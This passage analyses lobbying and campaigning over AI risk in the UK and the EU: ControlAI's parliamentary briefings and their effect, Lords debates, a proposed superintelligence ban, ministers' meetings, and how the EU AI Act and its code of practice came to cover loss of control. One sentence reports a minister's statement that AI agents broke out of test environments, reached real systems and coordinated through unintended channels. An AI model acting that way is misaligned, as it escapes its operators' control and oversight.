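About one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by mid-May 2025 agreed to support the campaign. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, according to an evaluation co-written by lgonza, a member of a volunteer network called the Torchbearer Community. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, one of them with the Prime Minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards.

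These figures imply that many signatories didn't need a briefing. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different politicians who were not yet supporters, a 48.5% success rate would account for about 78 of the 125 signatories. The remaining 47 or so, more than a third, would have signed some other way. According to the evaluation, some signed by email or before their meeting had started, and emails from members of the public led to five to ten signatures. It was right to exclude these people from the success rate, but their signatures show that some parliamentarians will sign when simply asked, and some of those who had a meeting would probably have done the same.

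The success rate also depends on who agrees to a meeting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ControlAI wrote to 600 parliamentarians, 160 accepted and 78 of those signed. The success rate would be 49% of those it met and 13% of those it contacted. If 50 of the 78 were already worried enough that they would have signed the same text by email, the briefings would have changed the position of 28 people, about 18% of those who attended. The published figures are consistent with this scenario, but also with one in which the briefings persuaded nearly everyone who signed.

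Without a comparison group, nobody can choose between the two. Zelizer's randomised briefings in an American state raised cosponsorship by only about 5 percentage points, although his bills were dull and he wasn't asking for a signature on the spot. ControlAI's staff are also campaigners, and experiments with legislators give weak evidence that who delivers a message may matter.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may reflect a better pitch, since García Martínez advises keeping about 80% of a pitch fixed and experimenting with the rest. But the two rates may not cover the same group, because the later one excludes anyone who already supported the campaign. Parliamentarians approached in 2026 could also see about a hundred colleagues' names on the statement, and had lived through another year of news about AI.

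The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places its speed of recruitment at or near the top, but the ranking depends on whether one counts all parliamentarians or only MPs. ControlAI has signed up about 94 parliamentarians a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But ControlAI had roughly 46 MPs after 16 months, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained the support of 87 in about a year. According to the evaluation, the People's Pledge had an easier task because the press was sympathetic and many MPs already disliked the European Union. These comparisons measure only how fast a campaign signs up supporters, so they can't show whether it changes legislators' minds.

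Lgonza and their co-author disclose their conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded the Torchbearer Community, ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft, and the evaluation ends by recommending more funding for ControlAI. The signature count is fairly trustworthy because the signatures are public and an invented one would be easy to expose, but outsiders can't check the number of refusals or the success rate.

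### What peers repeated

The clearest evidence that the briefings affected public debate comes from the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a short debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable and thanked ControlAI for supporting him "in preparing this speech" (Hansard 2026, the official record of Parliament). Baroness Ritchie of the Labour Party credited ControlAI's "helpful briefings" for her understanding that nobody had a technical solution in sight. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, told the Lords that modern AI systems are grown rather than built piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's 3% figure.

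García Martínez recommends these same lines because they are memorable. Amodei's remark was public, so a peer could have found it without her, but the thanks and shared phrases together make ControlAI the likely source. The briefings therefore seem to have influenced how some peers talked about AI, but they had less to do with why Fairfax cared. He told the Lords that he had worried about AI since reading a book on it decades earlier, and had spoken about it two years before, when the campaign did not yet exist. ControlAI probably helped him do more of what he already wanted to do, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying predicts.

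Although ControlAI helped with the debate, speakers also raised concerns other than extinction. Baroness Kidron thought dependence on American companies would become a danger long before any dramatic accident, and cited a new £240 million defence contract with the software firm Palantir. Baroness Bennett doubted that today's methods would ever produce human-level AI, and worried that flood forecasts that rely on AI would fail in a power cut. Foster also raised the issue of chatbots in children's toys. Baroness Browning drew on a briefing from a different body, the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which listed financial and mental harm among other harms.

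The House of Lords Library, which employs Parliament's own researchers, had also published a neutral background paper for the debate. It reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about whether and when the danger would become significant. It described ControlAI's proposed ban alongside recommendations from three other organisations. The paper was available to the public, and peers who had heard only ControlAI's pitch could read it for a more balanced account before speaking.

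Three weeks later the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who thanked ControlAI for its support, opened the debate. Of the ten speakers besides the minister, about half wanted a moratorium or something close to it, according to Hansard (2026). Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would develop superintelligence first. Lord Tarassenko said a moratorium would be unenforceable. He had reached that view after talking to colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute and at the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

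Tarassenko had also learned from talking to experts, but he preferred an ethics commission and compulsory safety tests. Most speakers accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous. They disagreed mainly about what Britain could do, and the people they had consulted may have had more influence on their views about that.

Debates like these are fairly easy for someone who cares about the subject to get, and they end without a vote on any law. PauseAI, another campaign group, helped as well as ControlAI. An MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI and urged colleagues to read its briefing (Hansard, 2025).

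### From the statement to a ban

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties cosponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause severe harm to human life on a large scale. The emergency could arise "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. This would have covered hackers using AI as well as AI acting alone, so MPs who doubted the danger of AI acting alone probably found the amendment easier to support.

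The government did not take up the idea. In June MPs debated the bill and voted on three amendments. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that they rejected one about reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed the bill among the government's responses to AI risk without mentioning any power to shut down data centres.

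On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI wrote it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would restrict work that could lead to superintelligence, create criminal offences, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that private members' bills, which ordinary legislators introduce without the government, very rarely become law.

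The bill defines the forbidden systems by their ability to cause serious damage to "the security of the United Kingdom" by getting around human authorities. Sobel also warned MPs of a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI begins its briefings with extinction, but its statement and its bill rely mainly on national security. Schumer's group had treated advanced AI as a security issue too, although it recommended much less. Parliament is used to banning things on security grounds, and a legislator can support the bill for that reason without deciding how likely extinction is.

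Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI's milder statement had 93 Westminster signatures in May, so 70 for an outright ban is a lot, and suggests that many of the statement's supporters wanted stronger action than its cautious wording called for.

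But the briefings were not the only influence. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and Sobel, writing that month about the case for a ban, called the danger "an early warning shot". The campaign may have contributed mainly by having a bill, a sponsor and a list of sympathizers ready when the news broke.

The government refused to back the ban on superintelligent AI but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). This was consistent with what ministers had told the Lords in January, when Lord Leong and Baroness Lloyd both said that regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Lloyd would not speculate about new laws. In July another minister promised a bill to make regulation support growth (Hansard, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

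The government's language about control did become more urgent. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament the day before Sobel's bill that AI agents had broken out of test environments, reached real systems and coordinated with one another through channels their operators had not intended. He warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it. He announced £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also wrote that existing security practices would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, and he did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

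Narayan presented the statement as a response to those incidents. His own government's AI Security Institute was responsible for one of them. ControlAI's meetings with backbenchers are unlikely to have mattered more to him than that incident.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October the government still could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, was due to lead a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber. Lake planned to ask for binding rules and for Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek international cooperation. Before the debate he cited as evidence AI agents that had hacked companies and breached government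 systems, and an engineer who had left Anthropic with a warning. These events were public by then, so he hardly needed a private briefing to learn about them.

### Private briefings before public hearings in Canada

ControlAI has also briefed lawmakers in Canada, where one employee met 100 of them in about nine months. According to lgonza's evaluation, those meetings led to several hearings on the risks of superintelligence. If that is right, private briefings can lead to public hearings, where other witnesses can disagree and anyone can check the testimony. Critics of closed-door briefings have less reason to object to those that lead to hearings than to those that lead only to a lawmaker's signature.

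The evaluation does not explain the basis for its claim that the briefings caused the hearings. Committees choose their topics for many reasons, and AI was already in the news. A campaign group that helps bring about a hearing may also influence who testifies and how the committee frames the question. A hearing on superintelligence is less likely to spend time on fraud or discrimination, even if its panel is balanced.

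### Who reaches ministers

ControlAI mostly briefs legislators, but in Britain ministers decide what most new law will contain. The government usually has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable, so one unconvinced minister can outweigh a hundred convinced backbenchers. Other channels reach ministers more directly.

| Channel | Main audience | Risks that it carried forward |
|---|---|---|
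| ControlAI's briefings, from late 2024 | MPs, peers and devolved legislators | Loss of control and extinction |
| Downing Street meeting with AI companies, May 2023 | The prime minister | Disinformation, national security and existential threats |
| Technology department's meetings on AI, late 2024 to end of 2025 | Ministers | Unclear, since the public counts cover who attended, not what they said about risk |
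| Consultation on the 2023 white paper | Ministers and officials | Harms to society, misuse and loss of control, with existing regulators in charge |
| Lords committee inquiry, 2023–24 | Peers, with evidence in public | Mainly near-term security and social harms, copyright and market power |

Lgonza's evaluation of official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 found 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the technology department, about five a week. Industry attendees outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind attended 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined. Across all departments, the evaluation found at least 530 AI-related meetings with ministers, of which about one was with ControlAI.

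The numbers come from people who want to show that ControlAI is outmatched, though the underlying disclosures are public. The numbers leave out informal contact and meetings with ministers' political advisers. They are also weak evidence of how much risk is discussed, because a company may meet a minister about building a data centre and never mention safety. A department whose job includes attracting investment will meet many investors.

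Even so, with an imbalance of almost nine to one, ministers probably heard far more about what AI companies could offer than about what might go wrong. This fits the general argument about capture. The companies also have other routes into government. Leong told the Lords that the government had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, partly to secure access to their models. Hunt mentioned a scheme, backed by $1 million from Meta, to place AI experts in the civil service for a year.

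But politicians sometimes still discuss extinction when AI companies have access to them. On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. This was about 18 months before ControlAI started its briefings. Within a week the same three executives had signed the statement on extinction that García Martínez now shows to parliamentarians, so her campaign depends partly on warnings from the companies it wants to restrain.

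Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November and launched what is now the AI Security Institute. The meeting in May may have encouraged him, but so may other events that spring. Hinton had left Google at the start of May, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

### A consultation and a public inquiry

The government had already begun a public consultation in March 2023 with a white paper, a document that sets out proposed policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government proposed that existing regulators apply common principles to how people used AI, and that it not regulate the technology itself. It asked the public about matters such as transparency, ways to seek redress for harm, and how regulators should handle the large models behind chatbots, but not about how likely AI was to cause extinction.

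More than 400 people and organisations responded to the consultation. The government replied in February 2024 and largely kept its plan, though it accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems would probably need binding rules at some point. It now sorted the risks into harms to society, misuse and "autonomy risks", its term for dangers that include loss of control, which was more prominent in the reply than in the white paper. The respondents may have contributed to this change, but a more obvious explanation is that Sunak had spent much of the intervening year on his summit and his institute.

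That same month a House of Lords committee published *Large language models and generative AI*, after hearing 41 witnesses and collecting more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models to guard against catastrophe, but thought that AI would almost certainly not threaten humanity's existence within three years, and very probably not within ten. It worried that the government had become too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety. It wanted more attention paid to nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, to the use of writers' and artists' work without permission, and to the economic opportunities. It also asked for stronger protection against capture by the industry.

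About 46 peers had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, so members of the Lords had taken two quite different public positions in little more than two years. The format probably explains part of the difference. The committee questioned witnesses who disagreed with one another, did so in public, and then had to agree on a report. ControlAI's guests heard one side in private and were asked for a decision at the end. The committee also had to choose among many problems, while ControlAI asked about only one.

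Timing is the other obvious explanation. The committee reported before any AI company had disclosed anything like the break-in at Hugging Face. A committee taking evidence now would spend longer on loss of control, although the incident does not refute the original forecast, which was about threats to humanity's existence. It would still hear competing accounts. In June 2026 Lord McNally, a current member of the same committee, told the Lords that its briefings on AI "seemed to come from two directions", and named the technology industry first (Hansard, 2026).

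## The European Union: expert groups, consultations and private negotiation

Three institutions make European Union (EU) law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly every law. The draft then goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and to the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments meet. Each amends the draft, and the two must then agree on a single text. They usually do this in "trilogues", closed negotiations between small teams from Parliament and the Council, with the Commission mediating.

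Outside advice can come in at any of these stages. The Commission appoints expert groups and holds public consultations before it drafts a law, and lobbyists and campaigners meet officials, MEPs and national diplomats until the text is final. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024, went through the whole process. It left a much fuller written record than Schumer's forums did, so outsiders can trace how a single risk, such as loss of control, was treated. The Commission's experts reduced it to a footnote in 2019, but by 2025 it was one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models promised to assess if they signed the EU's code of practice.

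### The expert group's red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. The Commission told applicants that their advice would not bind it. It had planned for at most 30 members but appointed 52. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher who sat on the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and noted that only four of the 52 were philosophers.

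Business probably had more seats than Metzinger's count suggests. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry members, half the group, because they included lobby associations. Metzinger's three categories already add up to all 52 members, so he presumably counted those associations as "civil society". The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to one of the associations, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. Breton (2022), then the EU commissioner for the internal market, told Parliament that the group had needed companies of different types and sizes to cover all its subjects.

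Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial recognition, and AI that hides what it is. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby association DigitalEurope, had made sure it was deleted. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

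The group dropped the term "red lines" before it consulted the public. A leaked early draft contained red lines, but in the draft it published in December 2018, the group listed "critical concerns" instead and acknowledged that its members had not agreed on them, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. More than 500 people and organisations commented over the next six weeks, and the group did not restore the red lines.

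The group also cut back its discussion of long-term risks, but industry was not the main force behind that cut. Metzinger and others had written a section on AI systems that become so intelligent that they act independently of people. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Only a footnote survived, in which some members named superintelligence as a possible long-term risk, though "many others consider this unrealistic". People who worried about superintelligence had their own informal access to the group. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) recalls in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, that he helped Metzinger draft passages that the group did not use.

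Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives the fullest reply to Metzinger. She coordinated the group for the Commission, so she had reasons to defend it. She writes that members argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their last meeting, and that these disagreements often did not divide companies from everyone else. The public comments were just as divided. She adds that the group worked by consensus, so no sector could impose its views on the others, and that any member could have written a dissent, but all of them, including Metzinger, signed.

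Consensus stops one side from outvoting another, but it also gives each determined faction something close to a veto, which mainly helps people who want a passage removed. A company could block a red line, or an academic a warning about superintelligence, and nobody could force the passage back in.

Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, though he still thought them the best in the world. His broader charge was "ethics-washing", which means organising ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, called the guidelines a significant improvement because a clear public standard makes it harder for companies to pick whichever principles they like. Hasselbalch, another member,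 acknowledges the power struggles in *A human centric approach to AI* but judges the negotiation a success, and says that matters such as citizen scoring need law anyway. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, are closer to Metzinger. They argue that the phrase "trustworthy AI" was open enough for every side to accept, while industry's demands dominated the text.

If the companies hoped that guidelines would replace a law, they were disappointed. In June 2019 the same group advised the Commission to consider binding rules. In 2021 the Commission proposed a law that would ban social scoring, restrict police use of live facial recognition in public places and require chatbots to identify themselves. Of the four examples from Metzinger and Bergmann's list, only autonomous weapons are not covered, because the Act excludes military AI.

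The group may deserve little credit for this. The campaign organisation Access Now had urged the Commission to set red lines itself, and many other organisations wanted bans. In 2020 two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Far fewer organisations in Brussels were campaigning on superintelligence at the time, and the Commission's proposal did not deal with it.

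### A questionnaire without loss of control

In February 2020 the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* and held a public consultation on it for almost four months. The consultation page lists the topics as support for AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. The Commission received 1,215 responses. Individuals sent 406 of them, companies and business associations 352, civil society groups and unions 160, academic bodies 152, public authorities 73 and others 72.

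Respondents to the Commission's AI consultation scored six concerns from one to five. *AI Consultation Response* (2020), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists these concerns as the possibility that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act for reasons nobody can explain, make it harder for victims to get compensation, or be inaccurate. The Commission reported in its summary that 90% of respondents considered breaches of fundamental rights an important or very important concern, 87% said the same of discrimination, and only 3% thought existing law was enough.

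These percentages partly reflect the choice of questions. Respondents could not rate loss of control separately, much as the British government's 2023 consultation did not ask about extinction. They could raise loss of control in a free-text box or attach a paper. Researchers at Cambridge, some of whom study existential risk, sent a detailed submission, published in full as *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020). GovAI, another research centre, warned about accidents and misuse in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. But officials can repeat a percentage much more easily than an argument from one of several hundred attached papers.

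Other subjects had the same problem. *What rights matter?*, an academic study of this consultation, begins by criticizing AI policy debates for paying little attention to social rights, which cover areas such as working conditions and welfare.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, put strict conditions on high-risk ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. General-purpose models did not fit this approach, because one company builds them and thousands of others put them to different uses. The Commission saw no need to define them, "as only high-risk use is regulated". The quotation comes from Council minutes used in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), an investigation for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels.

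Safety groups had objected to this gap early. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, whose president Max Tegmark later spoke at Sanders's Senate briefing, asked for the Act to cover the full and future risks of AI. The evidence in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* included a present harm, the language model GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had access to the Commission too, since their comments on the proposal mentioned "many useful discussions" with it.

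The Council first put general-purpose AI into its draft in November 2021. In 2022 France, which chaired the Council for the first half of that year, proposed duties for the companies that build it. Both steps came before ChatGPT's release, so it did not prompt them. The safety groups had asked for general-purpose AI to be included before the Council added it, but the released documents don't show that their requests caused the change.

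The companies fought the French plan hard, mostly in private. Google told the Commission that the plan "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of general-purpose AI. Microsoft wrote to the Council's next chair that the Act needed no special section on such systems. The American government sent a paper warning that the duties would be "in some cases impossible" to meet. In September 2022, OpenAI wrote to officials in a seven-page document, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023).

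Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) contrasted that paper with the company's public calls for stronger rules. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. That may well be true, but a company invited to comment on a draft has access that most critics lack.

In December 2022 the Council agreed that some high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to decide which ones, at least a year and a half later. Schyns called the delay a win for large technology companies, and thought in February 2023 that Parliament might follow the Council's example. ChatGPT's popularity upset that forecast. In March the two MEPs leading Parliament's work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight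 as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would catch many harmless activities.

The arguments also became much more public that spring. In April, twelve MEPs working on the Act, including Benifei and Tudorache, answered the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They found some of it alarmist but asked world leaders to hold a summit on very powerful AI. The AI Now Institute and dozens of experts called for strict rules on general-purpose models because these models were already causing harm. In June, 150 European companies protested that Parliament's rules would impose disproportionate costs and leave Europe behind the United States.

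The position Parliament adopted in June 2023 was a compromise. Companies would not face the full high-risk rules just for building a general-purpose model. But makers of "foundation models", the broad models on which other products run, would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Corporate Europe Observatory reads this as a retreat under lobbying. It was a retreat compared with March, but it still went much further towards regulation than the Commission's original proposal.

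### Who got the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted the meetings on AI that MEPs and senior Commission officials had disclosed that year. The table lists these counts alongside Schyns's earlier count, the expert group's final membership and the 2020 consultation.

| Channel | Total | Business | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper consultation, 2020 | 1,215 responses | 29% | 13% | 13% |
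| Expert group, final membership | 50 members | 46% | 34% | 12% |
| MEPs, up to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 meetings | 56% | 13% | 13% |
| MEPs, 2023 up to 12 October | 277 meetings | 67% | Not reported | About 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 meetings | 87% | 1% | 12% |

Business had a larger share of the private meetings than of the consultation or the expert group, as critics of access would predict, while academics, public bodies and ordinary citizens had a smaller share. Civil society's share hardly changed across the three channels. Senior Commission officials disclosed only one meeting on AI with academics or research institutes in 2023, when they needed independent advice on a new technology.

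The register has large gaps. Most MEPs did not have to report meetings at that time, and one far-right group reported none on AI. Assistants never had to report theirs, although one told Schyns that clever lobbyists go to assistants because assistants do the drafting. Companies may also have come to discuss investment or subsidies. Some civil society groups also met MEPs often. BEUC had 18 meetings in Schyns's count, second only to Google's 28.

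Lobbyists mostly met politicians who were likely to agree with them, as Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts. The two main centre-right and liberal groups in Parliament accounted for 61% of the industry meetings and 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left had nearly half of the civil society meetings and proposed the strictest rules for general-purpose AI. Lobbyists probably gave politicians in both camps arguments and wording more than they changed their minds.

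Pieter Bouwen's *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (2002) offers an explanation for why business gets more time with the Commission. Bouwen treats access as an exchange in which each institution gives access to whoever has the information it lacks. The Commission has a small staff and drafts technical laws, so it wants expert knowledge, which large firms have. National governments want to know what a law would do to their own industries. If Bouwen is right, business would still get more time even if every official were fair, because the Commission would need to know how AI models work.

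### The negotiation of December 2023

Trilogues on the Act began in June 2023. The public could not see the drafts, but some companies kept up with them. Microsoft sent governments an "updated position" that addressed a plan for extra rules on the most capable models. It was dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan. Meta sent a 134-page document in the negotiators' own format, with a column for its preferred wording. Corporate Europe Observatory got these papers from the Swedish government through a freedom of information request.

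Because the papers are so specific, readers can compare what companies asked for with what the final Act requires.

| What companies wanted | Who asked | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules for general-purpose AI | Microsoft, 2022 | Documentation and copyright duties for makers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open models |
| No extra tier for the most advanced models | Google, October 2023 | Extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |
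| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google and Microsoft | A public summary of the training content |
| Transparency rules for images, audio and video only | Microsoft | Chatbots must identify themselves, and companies must mark AI-made text too |
| Reports on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Records of energy use |
| No reference to independent experts | Microsoft | Tests of the most advanced models, which companies may run themselves |
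| A company's own assessment of whether a listed use is high-risk | Many technology companies | Self-assessment, with exceptions |

The companies lost the first four of these and largely won the other three. Their wins mostly concern who checks their work, which matters because a rule against discrimination is weaker when the company decides whether the rule applies to it. But the record does not support the strongest version of the capture argument, that the best-connected firms write the law.

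Publicity also had some effect on the last item in the table. More than a hundred organisations attacked self-assessment as a "dangerous loophole", and Parliament's lawyers criticised it in an opinion that became public. Negotiators kept self-assessment but added limits. Under the final Act, a system on the high-risk list that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and a company that exempts a listed system must register it.

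Governments were a bigger obstacle to rules on advanced models than American companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France had proposed the first duties for general-purpose AI only the year before, though it did so as the Council's chair. Since then, the French company Mistral had been founded and had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and campaigning against the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blames intense lobbying for the governments' change of course. Bouwen's theory offers the simpler explanation that France now had a company of its own to protect.

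The three institutions reached a deal in December after negotiating for about 36 hours. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reports that all makers of general-purpose models would have to meet basic transparency requirements unless they released the model as open source. Makers of the most powerful models would also have to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. As theorists of closed-door bargaining would expect, both sides gave up demands they had defended in public.

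The legislators added loss of control to the Act along with those duties. The introduction, which helps courts interpret the law but does not bind anyone by itself, lists systemic risks that include discrimination, models copying themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase appears word for word in the declaration that governments and the EU had signed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. That public declaration is the most likely source of the wording, although diplomats had negotiated it in private too.

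Corporate Europe Observatory argues that attention to existential risk helped the companies by getting them meetings with leaders and distracting from present harms. It may have done both, but the companies also ended up with legal duties concerning that risk, and Google had tried to stop the tier that contains them.

### Two ways into the code of practice

The Act says little about how a company should assess systemic risks. The Commission left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which companies could sign to show they were complying. In September 2024 it appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, who had warned Schumer's forum about catastrophic risk, chaired one of the four working groups.

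Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could attend plenary meetings and comment on successive drafts, which the Commission published. Companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the experts, while other participants had to share large meetings with hundreds of people. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* that the workshops gave these companies additional and better access. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that the campaigners saw this as giving the companies "structural advantages".

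The Commission had a reasonable case for separate workshops. The Act allows it to invite model makers to help draft the code and gives everyone else a supporting role, and only the companies could say whether a test was practical. Its case was weaker near the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that a few leading American companies were getting privileged access just as the text became final. According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

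In the December 2024 draft, the experts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that all makers of the most advanced models had to assess. In the March 2025 draft, they moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Benifei and other legislators who had negotiated the Act protested publicly. The final code of July 2025 requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

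This is the clearest European case of loss of control being given higher priority while a present harm was given less, and it happened in the process where AI companies had special access. The companies may have found the four risks easier to accept because several companies already tested for weapons, hacking and loss of control. Bengio's influence is another possible explanation. The experts could also argue that other parts of the Act covered discrimination in hiring or lending, but nothing else in it covered a model that escapes its developer's control.

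Not every company with access got what it wanted. Meta called an early draft of the code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper and refused to sign the final version. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*). The copyright chapter kept a commitment that the companies' web crawlers would respect copyright owners' objections, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service.

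### A delay and a ban

When the code appeared in July 2025, the Commission was still saying it would not delay the Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many of the rules on AI in hiring, schools and public services will therefore start 16 months late.

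Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the proposal with companies' lobbying papers, article by article, and found many of the same points in both, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's summary, *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026). Technology firms were spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023, and declared 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

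But companies had also publicly asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, signed an open letter requesting a two-year pause. The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were not ready. Lobbying and late standards may both have mattered, and their effects are hard to separate because companies help to write the standards. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that consultants in the standards bodies did not have to reveal their clients, and that confidentiality rules prevented members from speaking publicly about the work.

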